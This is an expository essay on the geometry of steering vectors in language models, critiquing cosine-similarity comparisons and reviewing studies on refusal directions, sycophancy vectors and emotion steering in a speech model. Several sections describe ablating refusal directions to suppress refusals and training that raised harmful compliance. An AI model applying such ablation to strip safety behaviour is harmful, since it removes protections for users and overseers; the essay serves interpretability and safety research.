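*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the observation that training does not determine the angles between a language model's output vectors. In its last step, the model takes the final activation $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$ and an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$, and makes the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$. If we multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the final activations by the transpose of $A^{-1}$, every dot product between the two kinds of vector stays the same, and so does every probability. The angles between the output vectors can change, but this has no effect on the training objective.

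They propose to choose by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change freely without the other, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes the directions for any two such concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues then assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the other. This leads to a formula they can compute:

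$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. In effect it whitens the output vectors.

Requiring perpendicularity leaves $d$ numbers free, so the formula depends partly on a choice. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1. The formula also applies to output vectors. Steering vectors at the last layer are differences of activations, and the matching inner product for them uses $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ itself instead of its inverse. Whitening activations with their own covariance is therefore a different operation, which the theory does not directly support at a middle layer.

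*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post critical of this work, reports that the perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including between concepts that should not show it. Whitening can create it. For example, whitening the corners of any triangle in a plane with their own covariance makes the triangle equilateral. More generally, if there are $k$ points in $d$ dimensions and $k \le d + 1$, whitening generally leaves them equally far apart, with every cosine equal to $-1/(k-1)$, and erases their original structure. Park and colleagues had 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so their case is not this extreme, but a few hundred prompts in that many dimensions would be.

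A more radical position is that no inner product is privileged. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) points out that a network which computes $Wh$ from an activation $h$ gives the same output if $h$ becomes $Dh$ and $W$ becomes $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $D$. When Cain tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, its predictions did not change, but the cosines between pairs of activations moved by 0.13 on average. They moved by 0.05 in a network that classifies photographs. On this view, whitening is one convenient choice of coordinates among many.

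The argument has less force for the residual stream than for those networks. Transformers rescale each activation by its ordinary length before a layer reads it. Rotating the whole stream changes neither that length nor the cosines. Stretching the stream does change the length, so adjusting the weights cannot fully compensate for it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes a related distinction between the residual stream and the queries and keys, which are the vectors that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens to read. Queries and keys can be stretched in opposite ways without affecting the model, so angles within their space are arbitrary. The same change leaves the residual stream untouched, so it doesn't rule out any claim about angles there.

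Yao and colleagues also note that researchers add an assumption when they compare steering vectors, because a cosine requires an inner product and a mean difference does not. They accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model, but argue that a broader claim needs evidence that the angles recur across training runs.

The ordinary cosine has a practical advantage for steering work, because its square is the share of one vector's squared length that ablating the other removes. The whitened cosine measures overlap relative to the variation in ordinary text. If the two lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the choice of inner product, and readers need to see both.

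### A whitened comparison of refusal and reasoning

The choice affects published claims. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied why training on harmless reasoning problems made two Qwen2.5 models more willing to fulfil harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 13% of such requests before training and 25% after. They computed a safety direction from refusals minus compliant answers to 520 harmful prompts, and a reasoning direction from correct minus incorrect solutions. The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger one. Its typical size was 0.13, but it reached −0.75 near the end of the larger model. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes the model away from safe behaviour.

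Cosines between random directions would have a spread of about 0.02, and the reported values are well outside that range. But the whitening uses a covariance matrix estimated from only 600 activations, in spaces of 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions. In a sample that small, at least 1,449 directions in one model and 2,985 in the other have no variance. To make the matrix invertible, Zhu and colleagues added 0.001 to the variance in every direction. The inverse then gives the directions with no variance a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction whose variance is about 1. The whitened cosine may therefore mostly reflect parts of the two vectors about which the 600 activations contain no information.

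The contrast sets are another reason for doubt. The correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were written by the model, so the reasoning direction also reflects a difference in authorship. The refusals all used one fixed template. The whitened cosine in the smaller model was already +0.47 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, which suggests that the similarity comes from surface features of the texts.

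Even a reliable negative whitened cosine would not support the conclusion by itself. With the variances of 9 and 1 from before, the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$ have a whitened cosine of −0.32 but an ordinary cosine of 0.61, so moving an activation along the first would increase its component along the second. Zhu and colleagues measured the movement directly with the ordinary dot product, which is better evidence. In the larger model, training shifted activations away from the safety direction at every layer they had selected. In the smaller model, the shifts had mixed signs and nearly cancelled. Penalising the movement during training reduced the larger model's rate of harmful answers to 11%. This supports a role for the safety direction, regardless of its angle to the reasoning direction.

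### SteerCheck's three kinds of comparison direction

Chance matters for steering effects as well as for angles, since any sufficiently large push changes what a model writes. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, computed from 128 pairs of answers at layer 28. They compared it with 960 other directions, 320 of each of three kinds:

- random directions in the whole space;
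- random directions within the eight dimensions where activations varied most;
- sign-shuffled directions, for which they flipped the sign of each paired difference at random and then averaged as usual.

To make the comparison fair, they scaled every direction so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They then measured how much each direction changed the score for the non-sycophantic answer. The real vector changed it by 4.23.

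| Comparison directions | Spread of cosines with the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Number stronger than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Eight main dimensions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-shuffled | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The first spread matches $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a model with 5,120 dimensions. The second is nearly $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354, the value for a vector lying entirely within the eight dimensions, so roughly nine tenths of the real vector's squared length lay in those dimensions. If vectors for other behaviours are equally concentrated there, their cosines would have a spread of about 0.3 even if the behaviours were unrelated.

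The vector passed the test on average effect against the first two kinds of direction. It narrowly failed against the third kind, the shuffled directions, because four of them had a larger average effect than the real vector. But all four were similar to the real vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Among the shuffled directions, effect and cosine with the real vector had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the strongest were largely copies of it.

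Shuffling can preserve the direction even though it cancels part of the average. Take four paired differences, $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with mean $(3, 0)$. Flipping the sign of the last one changes the mean to $(1.5, 0.5)$. The new vector is about half as long, but its cosine with the original is 0.95. Cosine ignores the lost length, and Luo and colleagues' adjustment of steering strength made up for it.

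For $n$ differences $d_i$ and a real vector with unit direction $u$, the component of a shuffled vector along $u$ has a spread equal to the root mean square of $d_i \cdot u$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The shuffled vector's length is about the root mean square of $\lVert d_i \rVert$, also divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, leaving

$$\text{spread of the cosine} \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}.$$

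More pairs therefore do not make the shuffled vectors less similar to the original. For this vector, $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, the simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and $A$ correlated with it at 0.98. $A$ increases as the pairs agree more with one another. In tests by Braun and colleagues, that agreement was associated with successful steering, so the vectors that steer well tend to be those whose shuffled versions stay most similar to the original.

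Luo and colleagues say that this does not make the shuffling test invalid. Its validity depends on whether the two answers in a pair would be interchangeable if the behaviour made no difference. They were not fully interchangeable here, because the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes".

The effect was far from proportional to the cosine. Random directions, whose cosine with the real vector was about 0, had over a quarter of its effect on average. Directions with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of the effect, those near 0.5 had 85%, and those near 0.9 had 97%. At −0.88 the effect reversed, to −80%. So the direction matters, but many quite different directions produce most of the effect. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool three kinds of direction that differ in more than their cosine. Luo and colleagues also calculated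 the cosines only after seeing the main test's result.

The test's second requirement concerned the questions where steering worked worst, and the vector failed it against all three kinds of direction. On at least seven of the 128 questions, the vector moved the score the wrong way by 1.5 or more. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the whole test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the test can be passed.

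Luo and colleagues then tested the vectors on new facts, with one user who was wrong and one who was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the right user. The vectors seem to have made the model contradict people, which fits the "No" at the start of every non-sycophantic answer. Comparing the vectors with any of the three kinds of comparison direction could not have revealed this.

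### Choosing a comparison

A null is a comparison case without the relation under study. Each of the nulls above corresponds to a different question about a cosine.

| Question | Compare with | Cosine to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Are the vectors closer than arbitrary directions? | Random directions | 0, with a spread of $1/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Could sampling noise and a shared reference explain it? | Texts assigned to the sets at random, with the same reference sample | $n_b/(n_b + n_r)$, or 0 with separate reference samples |
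| Could dominant directions explain it? | Random directions that vary as the activations do | 0, with a wider spread |
| Are these two behaviours more alike than most? | Unrelated behaviours put through the same procedure | Whatever the procedure gives |
| Could the two vectors be the same direction? | Repeated estimates of one behaviour | The noise ceiling |

Claims about shared mechanisms nearly always need the fourth comparison. The researcher picks a range of behaviours with no plausible connection, writes prompts for them in the same format, subtracts the same kind of reference and reads the same layer and position. The resulting cosines include the effects of the shared reference, the dominant directions and the prompt format, so the researcher doesn't need a formula to estimate those effects. In the study of 24 fine-tuned copies of a model, all 276 cosines were positive, so the other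 pairs are a far better guide than zero to the cosine a given pair would have by chance.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) builds such a null for directions that represent number in images, using the cosine between the estimated direction and the differences between randomly paired images from the same datasets. Some apparent agreements between datasets were indistinguishable from this null.

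*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* gives an example where zero is the wrong baseline. One theory holds that a general concept's vector should be perpendicular to the difference between a more specific concept's vector and the general one. On whitened activations, the measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68. This is close to the −0.70 found when a random, unrelated concept replaced the general one, so it isn't evidence of strong opposition. In each case, the same concept vector appears on both sides of the comparison, with a minus sign on one side. If the two concepts' vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, that alone gives a cosine of −0.71.

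Twenty unrelated behaviours provide 190 cosines for such a null, but each vector appears in 19 of them, so one odd vector can distort all 19. Choosing the behaviours also takes judgement. Flattery and dishonesty are too closely related for their cosine to belong in the null, and a researcher who selects the unrelated behaviours after seeing the cosines can set the chance level almost anywhere.

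## When vectors diverge but steer alike

A cosine similarity well below the noise ceiling shows that two vectors point in different directions. Researchers can tell whether the model responds to them differently only by steering it with each one and comparing its behaviour.

### The steering and ablation matrix

The test tries every vector on every behaviour.

1. Scale the vectors to a common length and choose several strengths, from one that barely changes the text to one just short of making it incoherent.
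2. Steer with each vector at each strength on the same new prompts. Score every response for every behaviour in the comparison, and also for coherence and an unrelated skill such as arithmetic.
3. Subtract the scores the model gets without steering. For each strength, this gives a table with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour.
4. Add rows for random directions and for unrelated behaviours whose vectors use the same reference texts.
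5. Repeat with ablation, on prompts that normally produce the behaviours.

If each vector changes only its own behaviour, as Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly found for agreement and praise, the large numbers lie on the diagonal. If two rows match at every steering strength, their vectors are interchangeable for the behaviours in the columns. The comparison needs more than one strength because two vectors that both push a score to its maximum will match there, however much they differ otherwise.

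### Sharing the part that acts

Rows can match despite a low cosine because some directions affect later layers much more than others. Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation. The first drives refusal, the second makes the model mention harm, and the third makes it ask for missing information. Let the vector for harmful requests be $v = (1, 2, 0)$ and the vector for unanswerable questions be $w = (1, 0, 2)$. Their cosine is 0.2. The interventions change the activation $(3, 1, 1)$ as follows.

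| Intervention | Refusal | Mention of harm | Request for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $v$ | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Add $w$ | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Ablate $v$ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Ablate $w$ | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A researcher who scored only refusal would find the two vectors identical.

The toy model also shows why a vector that is good enough for steering may not work for ablation. Only 20% of the squared length of $v$ lies along the refusal axis, so ablating $v$ lowers the refusal number only from 3 to 2. Ablating the average of the two vectors, $(1, 1, 1)$, lowers it to 1.33. If eleven categories each had their own second component, the average of all eleven vectors would have 73% of its squared length along the refusal axis.

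Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found something similar in real models. They made three refusal vectors each for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: a mean difference, a vector trained on examples of the wanted responses, and a vector trained on pairs of wanted and unwanted responses. The cosines between the three were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they estimated which connections between the model's components carry its effect to the output. In Gemma, about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer recovered 85% of the mean difference's effect.

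These sets of connections, or circuits, overlapped by roughly 90% between vectors. More importantly, the circuit found with one vector also accounted for most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large accounted for less than 10%. Cheng and colleagues could also set about 85% of the entries in the Gemma vectors, and 96% in the Llama vectors, to zero while keeping most of the effect. The remaining entries coincided across the three vectors far more often than expected by chance.

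This is the best direct evidence that steering vectors can share the component that changes the model's behaviour and differ in the rest. However, it covers only one behaviour, and random circuits are a weak comparison. A vector for something unrelated, such as writing in French, might act through much the same circuit if those connections transmit any large change made at that layer.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

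Joad and colleagues found the cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 by comparing vectors for eleven categories of request that a model should or does turn down. Seven concern safety and content, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that the model can't properly answer, because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person.

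In Gemma 2 9B the cosines ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. They averaged 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the groups. Repeated estimates of a single category's vector had cosines of about 0.98 with each other. That figure is slightly inflated, because two of the categories had only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 from one of them must share at least 14. But sampling noise can't explain a drop from 0.98 to 0.42.

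Joad and colleagues then steered with each vector on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At the strength they report first, every vector made Gemma refuse roughly 90% or more of both kinds. They concluded that the vectors act as a single control knob, which decides whether the model refuses, while the choice of vector mainly affects how. (The vector for incomplete requests was an exception elsewhere. In Qwen 7B it produced refusal rates of 50% and 47%, so it seems to have done almost nothing.)

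Rates this close to 100% are too high to reveal a difference. An appendix gives Gemma's results at four steering strengths, and the share of harmless prompts the model refused is much more informative.

| Strength | Four vectors for requests the model can't answer | Seven vectors for safety and content |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 20–24% | 21–29% |
| Second | 38–40% | 56–82% |
| Third | 47–71% | 96–100% |
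| Strongest | 88–97% | 98–100% |

At the second and third strengths, the two groups don't overlap. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the sampling error is about five percentage points, far less than the gap between the groups. The groups separated by cosine similarity therefore also differ in their effects, which the headline comparison didn't show.

The vectors may still affect refusal through a single mechanism, with some needing less strength than others. At the third strength, the vector for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The vector for help with crimes had nearly the same effect, 98% and 66%, at the second strength. Perhaps the safety vectors have a larger component along whatever direction drives refusal. However, this is weak evidence that the vectors share the same trade-off between refusing harmful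 and harmless prompts, because both were already near the maximum on harmful prompts.

It is also uncertain how far any vector moved Gemma from its normal behaviour. Joad and colleagues chose harmful and harmless prompts so that the unsteered model had refused half of each, and they take 50% as the baseline. But when they reran Llama 3 8B without steering, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. Comparisons between vectors at the same strength don't depend on this baseline.

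#### What the eleven vectors have in common

Ten of the eleven vectors subtract harmless prompts from the same pool, taken from the dataset WildGuardMix. A shared reference alone gives a cosine of about 0.5 when all the sets are equally far apart. The four vectors from a second dataset, SorryBench, had an average cosine of 0.48 with the four vectors for requests the model can't answer, which came from a third dataset. Two other safety vectors took both their harmful and their harmless prompts from a single dataset, so general differences between datasets could cancel. Their average cosines with the four vectors for unanswerable requests were only 0.24 and 0.12. This suggests that much of the 0.48 came from the shared harmless pool, though the comparison covers only a handful of vectors, and their prompts also differ in content.

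Suppose every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.5 because all the vectors share a component along one direction. Each vector then has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with that direction, so steering with it moves activations 71% as far along the shared direction as steering with a vector of equal length that points exactly that way. It is therefore not very surprising that vectors with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 produce similar refusal rates.

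The shared direction could represent refusal, or it could represent the difference between ordinary harmless requests and anything unusual. It would help to compute another vector by taking the mean activation on odd requests that the model answers, such as requests for limericks about tax law, and subtracting the mean activation on the same harmless pool. If steering with this vector also made the model refuse more often, the shared direction would not be specific to refusal.

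Joad and colleagues also computed a vector from harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, minus harmless requests that it had answered. Its cosine with the usual refusal vector, which is computed from refused harmful requests, was only about 0.10, although repeated estimates of the new vector had a cosine of 0.77 with each other. Both vectors contrast refusing with answering, so they should have been much closer if refusing were the main component of each. The usual vector therefore probably largely reflects the harmfulness of the request.

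They also looked for the shared part with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose frequency rose most from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. At each of three layers, 878 to 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. I would expect some of this overlap anyway, because the categories share harmless prompts. The autoencoder's features also fire rarely, so the lower ranks may consist largely of features with nearly equal increases, ordered the same way for every category.

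#### Differences in how the model refuses

When steered with the vector for requests that treat it as a person, Gemma answered a question about stealing money by saying that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the vector for incomplete requests, it said that it didn't understand. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify 25 refusals per vector by the reason given. Gemma cited its own limits in all the refusals under the first vector and treated the request as unclear in 76% of those under the second. Under most safety vectors, almost all the reasons given were about safety. The pattern was weaker in the other models, and in both Llama and Qwen the most common reason under the first vector was safety.

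The subject of the prompts doesn't seem to explain these differences, since every category covers many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind some vectors to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three added only four to seven responses that gave the target reason, and two added none. The increase from 6 to 26 is convincing, but the smaller ones could be noise.

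#### Ablation

Ablation gave much less uniform results. In Gemma, ablating any single category's vector removed at most 14% of refusals on prompts pooled from all eleven categories. The main text reports that ablating a vector mixed from all the categories removed 70% to 87%, depending on the model. The toy average predicts this result, which the main text presents as evidence of a shared core.

The appendix does not support the comparison. Vectors built equally from all the categories removed only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. The 87% figure comes from a vector built from a single dataset, and the other two figures are the best of five runs of a method that also filtered the prompts. In Gemma, the single-dataset vector removed 76% of refusals, while another vector from the same dataset removed 2%. The choice of individual prompts evidently mattered more than whether the vector mixed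 the categories.

Another ablation result is more reliable. Gemma originally refused every request in both groups. After ablation of one safety direction, it still refused 34% to 45% of the requests it couldn't answer, but no more than 15% in any safety category. So some refusals of requests it couldn't answer must rely on something this direction lacks, even though steering with vectors from either group can make the model refuse nearly everything.

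### How many directions a behaviour needs

Wang and colleagues call the smallest number of directions needed to control a behaviour reliably its steering dimensionality. A behaviour has dimensionality $t$ if both interventions get stronger, or at least no weaker, as the researcher adds directions up to $t$, and barely improve after that. Wang and colleagues count a response as a success only if it changes in the intended way and remains coherent.

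The finding that one direction controls refusal from safety training, while five do not reliably control instructed refusal, depends on this standard. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the instructed-refusal directions hardly reduced refusal in any of four test settings. In Qwen2.5 3B, it changed refusals but also damaged the text, which suggests that the directions carried abilities the model needs to write at all. Ablating the safety directions did little to stop instructed refusals, which is consistent with the refusals that remained in Gemma.

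I don't think this shows that instructed refusal is more complicated, because the two kinds of vector were computed differently. For safety refusal, Wang and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests and read the activation before the model answered. For instructed refusal, they compared refusals with helpful answers to the same questions and read the activation at the end of the answer. A direction read after the model has finished refusing may have little to do with the decision to refuse. Computing both kinds of vector at the same position would separate the two explanations.

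The result also covers only the subspaces that three standard methods found. Another set of five directions, or even a single direction, might work. Since a model that refuses when told to is following an instruction, preventing the refusal may require removing part of its ability to follow instructions, which would be hard to do cleanly with any number of directions.

### Perpendicular does not mean independent

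If two vectors are perpendicular, ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix the two components. Suppose the next layer adds the first number of an activation to the second, so that $(2, 1)$ becomes $(2, 3)$. Ablating the first number beforehand gives $(0, 1)$, which the layer leaves unchanged. The second number is then 1 instead of 3, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

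In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a direction that is perpendicular to the mean difference but also controls refusal. When they ablated either direction, activations in later layers aligned less with the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

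$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and the subscript marks the activation after ablation of the named direction. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears. By adding this condition to the optimisation, they found several directions that nearly satisfied it and still affected refusal, although each new one worked less well than those before.

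Ablating more of these directions together suppressed refusal further, and in Gemma 2 2B ablating four suppressed it more than ablating the mean difference. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. The joint effect shows that the directions are not duplicates, but the independence condition covers only the two directions being compared, and both could feed a third. Suppose a later layer sums the activations along the two directions, and the model refuses when that sum is high. Ablating either direction would leave the other unchanged, yet both would act through the same sum, and ablating both would have a larger effect than ablating one. The optimisation may have encouraged this convergence, because its target texts came from interventions with the mean difference, so it trained every new direction to reproduce the same effect.

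Wollschläger and colleagues also found cones of refusal directions, which are sets of up to five perpendicular directions for which any mixture with non-negative weights controls refusal. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough, because one direction can be enough even when many others would also work.

Nor does a cone of five directions require five mechanisms. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

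$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i \cdot d)^2 \le 1,$$

because the squared components of $d$ along perpendicular axes can't add up to more than its squared length. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with a single underlying direction. Adding any of them, or any non-negative mixture, would then push the model the same way. Ablation is harder to explain like this, since each direction would contain only a fifth of the squared length of $d$.

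### Can behaviour identify a direction?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes the general claim that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For a small push, the change in the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each entry of the activation. The null space of $J$ contains every direction $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$. For any such direction,

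$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Since $v_0$ can be as long as we like, the cosine between the two vectors can be as low as we like.

The algebra is correct, but the paper does not show that $J$ has a null space containing any nonzero vectors. A language model has far more logits than activation entries, so a change in any direction could affect the logits at least a little. The Jacobian also differs from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, which is a much stronger requirement than equivalence on one prompt.

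As evidence, the paper counts the directions in which activations from 200 prompts vary appreciably and treats the rest as inert. But so small a sample has no variance in most directions, so at least 90% of the space would appear inert in any model of this width. The 600 activations behind the whitened comparison of refusal and reasoning have the same problem. The count also measures only how much activations usually vary in each direction, and the output could still be very sensitive to a push in a direction where they vary little.

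The experiments compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random vector perpendicular to $v$. They covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Classifiers scored the resulting texts, and the average difference was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which the paper calls negligible. However, the paper describes $v_\perp$ as having length 1 and $v$ as an unscaled mean difference. If $v$ was much longer than 1, then $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ were almost the same vector.

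Equal effects from two vectors mean little unless the vectors have an effect. The paper states that steering worked, but its tables of trait scores compare steered conditions only with each other, not with the unsteered model. For sentiment in Llama, a second vector, computed as a principal component, had a cosine of −0.54 with the mean difference, yet the scores under the two vectors differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The reason may be that neither vector changed the sentiment much, which is a simpler explanation than two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions and making text equally cheerful.

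A test on the logits does include the unsteered model, and its results count against the claim. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ moved the logits by 85% to 105% of the distance that steering with $v$ had moved them. In Llama it was 54% to 84%, so the vectors were not in any null space in either model. The paper instead emphasizes that the perpendicular vector changed the logits only about 0.7 times as much in Qwen as replacing $v$ with a random vector did. But the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, even if the model responded equally to every direction, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does.

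The work on refusal gives good evidence that successful steering isn't enough to show that a vector is the direction the model uses, because vectors with low cosine similarity to each other can all succeed. The mean difference is still well defined, since the activations determine it, but it is still unclear which part of it produces the steering effect.

### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

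An extreme case comes from a 2024 blog post about Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers per activation. The post starts with a vector that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. It then uses gradient descent to find a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced the same activations at layer 16. This step was repeated many times, with each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Around 800 of the resulting vectors made the model write code, on prompts other than the one used for the optimisation.

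The bound on squared cosines severely limits how much of one true direction for code the vectors can contain on average, though some readers suggested that each contains a little. With 800 perpendicular vectors, the average squared cosine with any one direction is at most 1/800, so the average cosine is at most about 0.035. For comparison, two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.022, positive or negative.

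Length could make up for some of this. The original vector had length 7, and the later ones were around 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the supposed code direction. If that were enough to produce code, about one in 18 random vectors of the same length should also produce it, which would be easy to check. When the author shortened some of the later vectors to length 7, they stopped producing code.

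The vectors may share a small common component, because their means produced code again once the author scaled them back up. Such a component would add up across the vectors while the perpendicular remainders partly cancel. Before rescaling, the mean of the first 20 vectors had produced an ordinary refusal, which seemed to rule out a common component. A reply pointed out that the mean of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For 20 vectors of length 20, the mean has a length of about 4.5, which is less than the length at which single vectors had already failed.

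The layers in between may also respond non-linearly, so that many different changes at layer 8 lead to the same result. Another reader measured the activations at layer 16 and found them very similar under the different code vectors and much less similar under random ones. The code vectors had been optimised to produce that similarity, so the measurement shows that the optimisation worked, but not how. Other suggestions were that the model stores common features many times over, or that each vector promotes a different token typical of code and the model continues from that token.

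Because the vectors are so long, they may also push activations outside the range seen in normal use, as optimised vectors can. A suitable test, which the author proposed but had not run, is to let the model write code without steering and measure whether its activations have large components along any of the 800 vectors.

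## When vectors run parallel but the behaviours differ

A cosine close to the noise ceiling means that two vectors are hard to tell apart, but the model may still distinguish the behaviours. A high cosine can arise without a shared mechanism in three common ways.

A large component shared by two vectors can hide small differences between them. Suppose a toy speech model has three numbers per activation, which measure agitation, anger and surprise in the voice. Relative to neutral speech, the vector for anger might be $(3, 1, 0)$ and the vector for surprise $(3, 0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.9, because agitation makes up nine tenths of each vector's squared length. But a later layer that reads only the second number would respond to the anger vector and not to the surprise vector.

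Two properties can also occur together in the prompts. If a model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one, then "harmful minus harmless" and "refused minus answered" are the same subtraction on the same texts. Their cosine is exactly 1, however the model represents the two properties. A few exceptions barely lower it. Suppose harmfulness and refusal have perpendicular directions $d_h$ and $d_r$ of equal length, and half the requests are harmful. If the model refuses a share $q$ of the harmful requests and answers the same share of the harmless ones, the two vectors are $d_h + c\,d_r$ and $c\,d_h + d_r$, where $c = 2q - 1$. Their cosine is

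$$\frac{2c}{1 + c^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.98 when $q = 0.9$, and it is still 0.8 when $q = 0.75$ and a quarter of the requests are exceptions.

Finally, both contrast sets can contain the same nuisance factor, such as a favoured answer letter, a template or a small group of speakers.

### Emotions in a speech model

Pulak Kuli's *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* is a good example because it measured both the vectors and the information in the activations. It studied emotion in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli fed 800 recordings per emotion into Moshi's output, as if the model were speaking them, and averaged the activations over the last few frames. He subtracted the average for neutral recordings to get one vector each for anger, happiness, surprise and sadness. He then added a vector at three layers while Moshi spoke 720 emotionally neutral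 sentences, and a classifier estimated the probability of each emotion in the audio.

Steering for anger raised the average probability of anger from 0.001 to 0.18, but it also raised happiness from 0.16 to 0.33. Steering for surprise gave 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness. Steering for sadness worked much better, giving 0.65 for sadness, compared with 0.45 for real sad recordings. Four random directions of the same strength hardly changed the probabilities, so the rise in happiness was not simply an effect of steering at that strength in any direction.

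The cosines fit this pattern fairly well. When vectors were compared between separate halves of the ten speakers, happiness had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise, while anger had 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Sadness was more distinct, with a cosine with itself 0.58 higher than its cosine with the most similar other emotion. Dividing the cosine between anger and surprise by its noise ceiling gives a value above 0.9, much as in the toy example. If the vectors follow this pattern, the part specific to each of these two emotions makes up less than a tenth of its vector's squared length.

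Happiness is an awkward case for the study's title because it had the smallest margin of all, 0.01, yet steering for it made happiness the most probable emotion, at 0.48 against 0.28 for surprise. The component common to the three agitated emotions probably makes Moshi express happiness. If so, the effect isn't specific to the happiness vector, since the anger and surprise vectors also have it.

When Kuli computed all the vectors from the same ten speakers, about a third of the similarity between emotions came from the shared voices. The neutral recordings come from the same people, so their ordinary voices should mostly cancel, but the ways they depart from neutral don't. If one speaker gets louder for every emotion, for example, the added loudness ends up in all four vectors.

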